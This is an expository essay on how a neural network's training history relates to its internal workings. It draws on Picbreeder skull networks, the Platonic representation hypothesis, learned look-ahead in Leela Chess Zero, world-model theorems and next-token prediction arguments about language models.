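Later experiments found that gradient descent doesn't always produce fractured networks, so knowing that someone used it is not enough to tell whether a network is fractured. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, replaced its adjustable weights with random ones and trained it. With suitable settings, the hidden units became partly organised, and many were symmetrical. Some of the bred network's organisation therefore comes from its wiring. This weakens the original comparison, because the network trained to draw the skull had the same layers as the bred one but could use every connection between them.

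Do and colleagues also found a way to produce better wiring without breeding. When two units in a layer had nearly the same picture, they deleted one of them, then trained the network further and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units were clearly more symmetrical. To measure the effect, they disturbed each weight and asked a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, whether the object was still recognisable:

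score = weights that pass the test ÷ all non-zero weights

Three standard pruning methods scored 0 for the skull, butterfly and apple even when they left as many weights as the new method, which always scored above 0. The score therefore depends on which connections remain as well as how many. It also depends on the number of layers, and the best number differed between images. The score is imperfect because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes. The trained networks never became as well organised as the bred originals.

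It is also possible to change what training rewards. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a paper whose authors include Lehman and Stanley, added a second network that tries to compress the activity of the first. In one version it reduces each hidden unit's picture to two numbers and then tries to redraw it. The first network learns to minimise

total error = error in the picture + λ × error in the redrawing

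where λ sets the strength of the added penalty. A regular pattern is easier to redraw, so the penalty favours regular units. Networks trained in this way to draw the butterfly had more symmetrical units than ordinary ones, though not from every random start, and the successful examples drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether such regularity helps with new examples. They trained transformers to divide on a clock with 97 numbers, because training on the skull covers every point in the picture and leaves no new examples to test. With the usual penalty on large weights, the networks took a median of 98,000 steps to answer unseen problems correctly. Adding the most effective version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000. This is good evidence that the new penalty can help a network to generalise, but it does not show that ordinary training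 leaves large models fractured.

The human visitors may not have been essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. One skull from this rerun usually remained a skull when the weights of the network that drew it changed. That network's units were far less fractured than those of the network trained by gradient descent, but they did not neatly separate features such as the mouth and eyes.

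### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models may be fractured too. They compare the whole skull, which shows a network's output for every possible input, to a language model's answers to every possible question. A model could then give excellent answers while using separate, redundant mechanisms for what ought to be one skill.

Their examples are mostly of how models behave. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. In 2025, an OpenAI image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Separate mechanisms for adding pencils and animals, or for drawing human and ape hands, could explain these failures, but so could a single mechanism that worked less reliably on unfamiliar material.

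GPT-4 answered the question about animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues say it might have acquired one general method of adding, or it might have learned enough special cases to hide the fracture. Correct answers can't settle which, because two networks can produce the same output in different ways, as they did with the skull. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires looking inside the models.

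The skull is also an odd model for learning from text. The network was trained on every point of one picture, so it could succeed by drawing the two halves separately. A language model has to continue texts it has never seen, which is easier with a rule that covers many cases. The networks that learned to add on a clock face were also trained by gradient descent, and they replaced memorised answers with a compact method that worked on unseen pairs. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might unify a fractured representation, and propose training one network on many skulls to find out. They doubt that this would help with subjects that have little data.

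### Do large models end up alike?

Other researchers think large models become more alike as they improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that larger and better models converge on a shared representation that reflects the statistical structure of the world, even when they differ in architecture, task and type of data. If this is right, how a model was trained should matter less as models grow.

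To test the hypothesis, researchers give two models matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and compare which items each model represents as similar. One measure looks only at close neighbours:

neighbour overlap = average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common

If k is 10 and 4 of the 10 items closest to a photograph of a dog are the same in both models, the overlap for that photograph is 0.4. Another measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the two models' similarities between all pairs of items and usually gives a number from 0 to 1.

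*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected two measures of similarity between models, neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment, for the similarity that would arise by chance. According to Shi, Han and colleagues in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), neighbour overlap still grew with model size after this correction, but most of the growth in centred kernel alignment disappeared. *Revisiting* concluded that models converge only on which items are close neighbours. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may have removed the growth because of how it treats the best match among many layers, so they regard convergence of the whole arrangement of items as an open question.

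*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Some of the similarity may come from shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that average alignment between language models fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their inputs, but the similarity did not extend to the later steps that produce an answer.

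Shared data may account for more of the similarity between models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models robustly grouped concepts related by topic, but only one robustly grouped synonyms with little spelling in common. Words on the same topic often occur together in texts, so this suggests that the models share the statistics of their data more than a deeper grasp of meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that models trained on large datasets may develop similar useful structures without converging on reality.

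Even strong convergence would not refute Kumar and colleagues. Two models can represent the same photographs as similar while one has a single mechanism for symmetry and the other has several. Nearly all the large models in these comparisons also learned by gradient descent, so any fracture it tends to cause could be common to all of them. The evidence suggests that differences in data and architecture matter less than one might expect for some aspects of representation, but we can infer little from it about what a radically different process, such as breeding, would produce.

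### Could anyone have predicted the difference?

How a network was produced matters most when many internal arrangements would earn the same score and nothing else in the training favours one of them, as with the skull. A penalty, sparser wiring or the need to handle unseen cases can each reduce the number of arrangements that training is likely to reach. How the network was produced also matters more to someone who intends to keep changing it than to someone who only wants the picture, for whom the two skull networks are interchangeable.

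Woolley and Stanley predicted the general difference. They proposed in 2011 that a search for a fixed target would build its solution piece by piece and miss the regularities of the whole, and 14 years later the trained skull fitted that description. They relied on earlier results as well as on how the networks were produced, since they already knew that searches without a target had found smaller networks. Later experiments also show that "gradient descent produces fractured networks" is too simple a rule.

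Knowing the history in more detail would have supported a more specific prediction. Left-right symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between generations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull. Someone who had examined the network at generation 36 could reasonably have predicted that its descendants would build on that symmetry, but not that one of them would have a weight that makes a skull wink.

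## A chess network and the claim that the training recipe is the best explanation

The networks that draw skulls or add on a clock face are small, and researchers have described much of what happens inside them. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that anyone can do the same for a network that has learned something complicated. They think we understand such a network best through the code that trained it.

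### The argument from compactness

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a system in any meaningful way, people need a compact description of it.
2. Nobody has a compact description of a network trained on a complex task, and there may not be one.
3. The code that trains the network is compact. Its architecture, objective and learning rule fit on a few pages.
4. At least for now, then, researchers should study how such systems learn and develop.

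Lillicrap and Kording support the second premise by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows how many rules a player would need to be unbeatable at Go. People have tried for centuries to distil Go into books, without much success, because however many rules a book contains, the ones it leaves out still matter a great deal.

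Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any task that depends on a complicated world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could work this out from a general principle. A network that recognises objects has to store many such facts. When they wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could interpret those numbers.

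Lillicrap and Kording think the argument extends to brains. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, so the rules that build a brain may be simple enough to understand even if what the brain has learned is not. Some neuroscientists hope for a description at a level between those rules and the learned details, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without mentioning each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain "learns to work".

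They don't claim to have proved that a compact description is impossible, and they say someone may find one someday. But to be useful, they say, it would have to let engineers write a strong Go-playing network directly, without training it.

### A short recipe for chess

Their third premise is very plausible for AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess without seeing a single human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the recipe:

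1. A network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move (its policy) and a prediction of the game's result (its value).
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a search, which explores possible continuations 800 times. The policy guides which moves the search tries, and the value judges the positions it reaches.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the policy comes closer to the search's preferences and the value comes closer to the actual result.
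4. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

The error for the policy is

policy error = −(sum over moves of π × log p)

where π is the share of the search's visits that went to a move and p is the probability the network gave it. Suppose the search spent 90 per cent of its visits on a knight move and 10 per cent on a rook move. A network that gave each move a probability of 0.5 would have an error of 0.69, and one that matched the search exactly would have an error of 0.33, the lowest possible.

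AlphaZero is an awkward case for the argument as a whole, because its training recipe also generated its training data. Anyone with the code, the same random numbers and enough computing power could in principle reproduce every weight. In one sense, the recipe is therefore a compact description of the finished network, but as with the clock-face networks, retraining it would not reveal how it works. Lillicrap and Kording claim only that compactness is necessary for understanding. To show that the recipe explains how the network plays, they would also need to show that compactness is sufficient.

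The training recipe without its random numbers does not determine which moves the network prefers. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random start. Against the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of the networks gave a pawn move probabilities of 86 and 89 per cent, and the other two gave a knight move, the Berlin defence, 89 and 93 per cent. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good, so the task did not strongly favour either.

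The recipe also leaves open how the network chooses a move on its own. Programmers wrote the search to look ahead. Without it, the network has to choose in a single pass through its layers. It might compute what would happen after each move, or it might only recognise patterns in the current position, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

There was some reason to expect the network to look ahead. Its policy is trained to predict the outcome of a search, so anticipating what the search will find would help. The search also stops at a limited depth, sometimes halfway through an exchange of pieces, and the network can evaluate such a position well only if it accounts for the next captures. McGrath and colleagues could tell from AlphaZero's internal values whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead. But a network with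 a large enough stock of patterns could also predict many of the search's choices without looking ahead, so the training objective alone could not establish whether the network does so.

### Looking for the third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Their version of its network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, trained on searches guided by an earlier network. It keeps a separate list of internal values for each of the 64 squares. Even without the search that Leela runs outside the network, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

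The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since recognizing simple patterns might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of the remaining puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move, which is the third move in the sequence.

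To test this, they ran Leela on a puzzle and, partway through, replaced its internal values for one square with values from a slightly altered position, in which a piece might be missing or displaced. They chose alterations that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then measured the change in the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

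Replacing the values at the third move's destination (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers set aside the altered square and the first move's destination because they expected large effects there. Among the other 61 squares, replacing the values at even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

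They also found part of the route this information takes to the first move. Each layer has 24 attention heads, units that pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections between squares, and cutting only the one that carries this information lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the other 4,095 together had much less effect.

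Other heads connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

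Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the third move from Leela's internal values. It was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent when they trained it on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe alone would show only that Leela's internal values contain information about the third move. Together with the interventions, it is strong evidence that Leela uses a future move to choose the present one.

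However, the evidence covers only the kind of position that Jenner and colleagues selected. Most of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In ordinary games, Leela may choose most of its moves by recognising patterns. The researchers also say that they have no precise account of the algorithm and did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

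In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) addressed that last question using 609 positions in which Leela was almost equally likely to choose either of two moves. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, which suggests that it compares the two lines. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak ones from the seventh. The head in layer 12 responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred early or late in the sequence. That head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and a different head was more active when the line did not.

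Cruz says the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be compatible. Leela could recognise a promising rook move by its pattern and still use the consequences of that move to decide whether to sacrifice the knight.

### Solutions that the network drops

Knowing that Leela looks ahead is not always enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move Leela would play if its computation stopped there. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. In nearly half of these puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

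They repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working much as usual. The failures arose later, in the last layers, which increasingly favour safe moves, and 87 per cent of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the values in layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on Leela's moves, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same adjustment but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

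Someone who knew only the training objective would have expected Leela to play these moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the abandoned puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have had to favour the sacrifice to reduce its error. The researchers suggest that caution worked well in the positions Leela did train on and carried over to rare ones where it is a mistake. This explanation is also historical, but it depends on which games Leela learned from as well as on the training recipe, and the researchers thought of it only after finding the fault inside the network.

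### Concepts old and new

AlphaZero gives some reason to think that people can describe a trained network in terms they understand, which Lillicrap and Kording doubted. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in its network, including king safety, forks and the overall score that an older program, Stockfish 8, gives a position, and they found many of them. A simple formula applied to the values in one layer accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's score.

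McGrath and colleagues also tracked the concepts over a million training steps. Piece value began to influence AlphaZero's evaluation of positions at about 16,000 steps, and king safety and piece mobility at about 32,000. A second run developed its concepts in a very similar way, although runs could differ completely in their reply to the Ruy Lopez. Some features of the finished network are therefore much more predictable than others. However, the probes show only that information about a concept is present, and the researchers acknowledge that the network might be using something merely correlated with it.

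In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts that people did not already have. They compared AlphaZero's internal values along the line of play its search preferred with those along lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and if examples of it could teach a weaker network to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

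They then showed four grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage is based on 12 to 16 puzzles, and the new puzzles may have been easier, so the gains are only suggestive. The weaker network provides better evidence, because it learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. People can apparently put some of what AlphaZero learned into a form that others can use, but they are far from having a set of rules for playing as it does.

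### What the recipe is good for

These findings weaken the second premise but don't refute it. Researchers have compact descriptions of parts of a chess network, such as the head that carries information from a later move to an earlier one. The trigonometric method for modular addition is a compact description of almost a whole network, though Lillicrap and Kording could answer that addition is closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go. Nobody can yet write a strong chess network by hand from what researchers have found inside Leela, so by Lillicrap and Kording's standard the premise still holds for the network as a whole.

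The third premise still holds, and Lillicrap and Kording are right about the practical value of the training recipe. Someone with the recipe can change the architecture or the game and train another network, as DeepMind did for Go and the Japanese game shogi, while someone with only a network's weights can do little beyond using the network for the task it already performs.

But the recipe does not explain why Leela sacrifices a knight in one position and not in another. A partial account of its internal steps is more useful for that. Its usefulness casts doubt on the first premise, if that premise means that people must be able to describe a whole system compactly before they understand anything it does. An internal account can also help to improve a network. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that methods for looking inside networks were far from useful for this, but Sandmann's adjustment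 raised Leela's success on the broader set of puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent without retraining. Caution does more harm in puzzles than in ordinary games, however, so the gain may not carry over fully to ordinary play.

### What competence alone implies

It is sometimes possible to infer something about the inside of a system without knowing either its recipe or its parts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. By a model they mean an estimate of the probability that a given action, taken in a given state, leads to a given next state. The theorem has several conditions:

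- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can see the whole state, and it does not act at random.
- People can set it goals with up to n steps, including goals that offer a choice between two sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its allowed rate of failure.

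The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose that pulling a lever turns on a light with probability 0.7. The agent must pull it ten times and succeeds if it achieves either of two results: the light comes on more than r times, or it comes on at most r times. The goal is set up so that the agent's actions show which result it is pursuing. If r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so a perfect agent pursues that. If r is 7, "more than 7" has only a 38 per cent chance, so the agent switches to "at most 7". The switching point shows that the probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome reconstructs how the whole environment behaves.

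An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but Richens and colleagues showed that the error in an estimated probability is limited. If the true probability is P, then

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value. The maximum error shrinks as the agent manages longer goals. Agents that care only about the immediate result are an exception, because they need to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is, so their choices don't reveal the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

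The theorem does not apply directly to Leela, which has one goal and plays a game where captured pieces never return. Even if it did, it would not settle whether a network looks ahead. In the theorem, an agent contains a model if an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices. Two agents that always make the same choices therefore contain the same model, even if one consults it before acting and the other has learned each response separately. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

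The proof depends only on what an agent can do, not on how it gained that ability, so it applies equally to agents that evolved, were trained or were programmed by hand. If the theorem's conditions held for our ancestors, they would have needed a model of their environment whatever had made them so competent. But biologists would still have to explain why our ancestors became competent at all. Richens and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the result could make it unnecessary to explain abilities like planning by particular pressures on our ancestors, such as uncertain food supplies or complicated social lives.

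## A language model trained to predict the next word

The theorem by Richens and colleagues lets us infer something about the inside of an agent from what the agent can do. We can also predict how a system will behave from the task it was trained on. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for large language models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words before it, and it takes up most of such a model's training. McCoy and colleagues used this fact to predict which tasks would be hard for the models, and they were largely right. Many people go much further and conclude from the same fact that language models only predict words and do not think.

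### Predicting mistakes from the training task

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach. They take from the psychologist John Anderson the idea that a mind's goal, its environment, and the limits on its computation define the problem it has to solve. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, text from the internet, and the transformer architecture. They expected a model to have trouble wherever people use it for something other than the problem that shaped it. They compare this to back pain, which is common in humans partly because our body plan evolved for walking on four legs.

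During training, the model receives the beginning of a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "I wrote a", for example, "letter" should get a high probability and "waffle" a low one. Gradient descent then reduces the error:

error = −log P(actual next word | words so far)

The error is 0.69 if the model gave the actual word a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave the word a probability of 0.9. To produce text, the trained model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

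A model that answers a question is therefore looking for a probable output given the input. Bayes' rule divides this probability into two parts:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first part, the likelihood, is how well the input fits a possible output. The second, the prior, is how probable that output is as text, regardless of the input.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate the argument with a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". An encoded message has only one correct solution, so the likelihood of every other solution should be zero, and the prior should make no difference. But neural networks rarely produce a probability of exactly zero, and if a wrong solution keeps a small likelihood, a high prior can make it more probable than the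 correct one.

In one test, the correct solution was a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", so the two differ by a single letter. Suppose that a model gives the encoded text a likelihood of 0.6 if the word is "chanted" and 0.02 if it is "changed", but that "changed" is 100 times more probable in such a sentence:

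| Word | Likelihood | Relative prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| chanted | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| changed | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |

The model would then be more than three times as likely to produce the wrong word as the right one, and GPT-4 did write "changed". On sentences that McCoy and colleagues altered this way, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

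### Three predictions

The analysis led to three predictions. Models should do better when the correct answer is probable text, because the prior then helps them. They should also do better on tasks that are common on the internet, since a model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate its likelihoods poorly. Finally, they should sometimes do better when the input is probable text, but this effect should be weaker, because networks can usually handle unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

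McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. To make improbable sentences, they replaced some of the words in news sentences with less likely ones and shuffled the result, which produced strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
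| The answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The answer | Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

The effect of the task was especially clear with ciphers. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the internet. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts but fewer than 3 per cent with any other shift. When it failed on a rare shift, it often produced a famous quotation, including one from *Hamlet*. This fits the Bayesian analysis, because when a model's likelihoods are nearly uniform, its answer depends mostly on the prior.

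McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the input to have the weakest effect, and it did. It made little difference on most tasks, but a large difference when models had to give a public figure's date of birth. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model can answer only if it has seen that person's birthday in training. This is where the analysis implies that familiarity with the input should matter.

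McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would perform worse on some tasks than on others, not that they could never do them. They mostly asked the models for an answer without any working. When they told GPT-4 to work step by step, it decoded many more messages, but the same differences between probable and improbable cases remained.

The success owes as much to the training data as to the training task. Nobody could predict a peak at a shift of 13 without knowing how people use ciphers online. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of its answers, and that any statistical learner would do better on common tasks. A model trained to fill in missing words in the middle of a sentence might make the same mistakes. The experiments therefore support the claim that text statistics shaped these models, but they do not isolate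 the effect of predicting the *next* word.

These results reveal less about how the models decode shift ciphers. Someone who counts back through the alphabet should find a shift of 12 no harder than 13, so GPT-4's worse results on 12 are good evidence that it was not reliably using that method. But Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had a more general method, although it too had learned mainly by next-word prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places the approach at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. Bayes' rule shows which answers such a system will tend to favour, but the network need not contain separate parts that compute a likelihood, compute a prior and multiply the two.

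### Newer models

All of these figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they do not show what the best models can do now. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had also trained by reward to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On shift ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

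The effect of task frequency was much weaker. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, it was right every time, and with second letters, a rare task, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time. But it generated far more text in its hidden reasoning for the second letters, which suggests that the rare task was still harder. A difference in accuracy reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". The model then did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

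McCoy and colleagues conclude that a teleological analysis must include every kind of training a model has received. This is sensible, but it makes the approach harder to test. Training in reasoning should improve performance on ciphers, and training on text should leave some sensitivity to probability. Almost any result between the old pattern and perfect accuracy would fit the analysis, unless researchers can predict how strong each influence will be.

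*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted two artificial tasks into a model's training text at controlled frequencies. One was the modular addition that Nanda's group had studied. Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not, so task frequency should matter less as models grow. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on the same questions about a database before and after replacing its contents with values that contradict familiar facts. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to read one cell. When models had to combine several tables, the replacement reduced their accuracy much more, though stronger models lost less.

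*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one when the words are common and when they are rare. As the words became rarer, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 80.4 to 65.8 per cent on one type of passive sentence, but stayed at about 74 per cent on sentences about causing something to happen. Someone who knew only that the models had learned from text could have predicted that rare words would cause difficulty, but not which constructions would be affected.

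It may also be possible to measure a model's prior directly. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives models random strings of letters as if they were messages encoded with a shift cipher. A random string has no correct shift, so a consistent preference for one shift must come from the model.

### "Just" a next-word predictor

The more ambitious inference from the same history runs as follows:

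1. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the next word.
2. When someone uses the model, it still does nothing except assign probabilities to the next word, over and over.
3. Its answer to a question is therefore a prediction about how a text would continue, and not a conclusion that it reached by thinking about the question.

This argument has considerable merit. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the description "just next-token predictors", but accepts that current models are mechanically next-token predictors (a token is a word or part of one). The embers of autoregression seem to support the third step too, since a person working through a cipher letter by letter would not write "changed" because it is the more usual word. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also gives a technical reason to think that this kind of training is a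 poor way to produce a planner. It describes a planning task that a next-word predictor can fail to learn even from many examples of it.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. "Predicts the next word" describes the model's output, which many different computations could produce. Leela's network outputs only probabilities for chess moves, and researchers had to experiment on its internal values to show that it looks ahead. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of argument the Re-description Fallacy. It is equally correct to say that a model multiplies matrices, but neither description shows which internal causes lead to an answer. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares this to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain why the river takes the course it does.

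The task also sets no obvious upper limit on what a model might have to compute. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. To predict the professor's answer accurately, a model would have to work out what the professor would work out, so it would need to be at least as good at that piece of physics. The argument is strong for perfect prediction but weaker for existing models, which predict imperfectly and might do so without much physics. Like the theorem about world models, it also doesn't show how a successful model would reach the answer.

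The argument's first step is also out of date, because companies now train their models further, partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. But the reply to the argument doesn't depend on this further training, because even a model trained only to predict the next word could have acquired almost any method that predicts well.

### Levels of optimisation

Scott Alexander gave the best-known version of this reply in February 2026, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the sceptics confuse levels of optimisation. A process that improves something according to one criterion can produce a second process with a different criterion, which then produces the thoughts. He finds the same levels in people and in language models:

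| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Learning rule | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world and ordinary steps of thought | Knowledge of the world and ordinary steps of thought |
| Underlying patterns | Strange geometry in nerve cells | Strange geometry in a network |

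Evolution selected people for reproduction, but a student doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander argues that a model can likewise do a sum without considering which word tends to follow which. He is right that the sceptical argument wrongly assumes that a mind thinks about what it was selected for.

The second row of the table is more doubtful. Alexander relies on predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and adjusts its connections when a prediction is wrong. He says neuroscientists increasingly consider this a key principle of the brain, but they still dispute how much of the brain's learning it explains. People also learn by acting and by being hungry, hurt or praised. McCoy and colleagues think that next-word prediction probably plays some part in human cognition, but that people are less sensitive than language models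 to the probability of words, partly because people have many other tasks to perform.

Alexander can answer the sceptics with the case of evolution alone, which shows that a mind need not be thinking about the criterion that produced it. He needs predictive coding, the theory that the brain is a prediction machine, for his further claim that people and models are on an equal footing at every level. If the theory is wrong or covers only part of human learning, that claim loses much of its support.

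The objection also does not show that the third row is correct. Training does not fix a model's thoughts, but that does not mean they are similar to ours. Alexander writes that doing maths looks like "good, normal thinking" in both cases, with steps such as carrying the one. Someone would have to look inside a model to check this.

### Genes, tokens and Play-Doh

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), the philosophers Alex Grzankowski, Stephen Downes (who had criticised Simon's model of Krebs) and Patrick Forber object to the word "just" in a different way. They first ask why sceptics who say a language model is only predicting the next word don't go further and say it is only crunching numbers. The sceptics can answer that training adjusted the numbers for the purpose of predicting words. But companies then adjust the model again to give useful answers, so by the same standard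 its purpose has changed.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to Play-Doh, which was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children played with it and the company added colours and moulds. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and have not improved it for lubrication, so Grzankowski and colleagues say that displacing water is still its function. They think chatbots are more like Play-Doh. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who defines a model by its purpose, but it relies on the historical account of function and doesn't reveal the model's internal steps. It also gives no reason to deny that a model without the additional training is just a next-word predictor.

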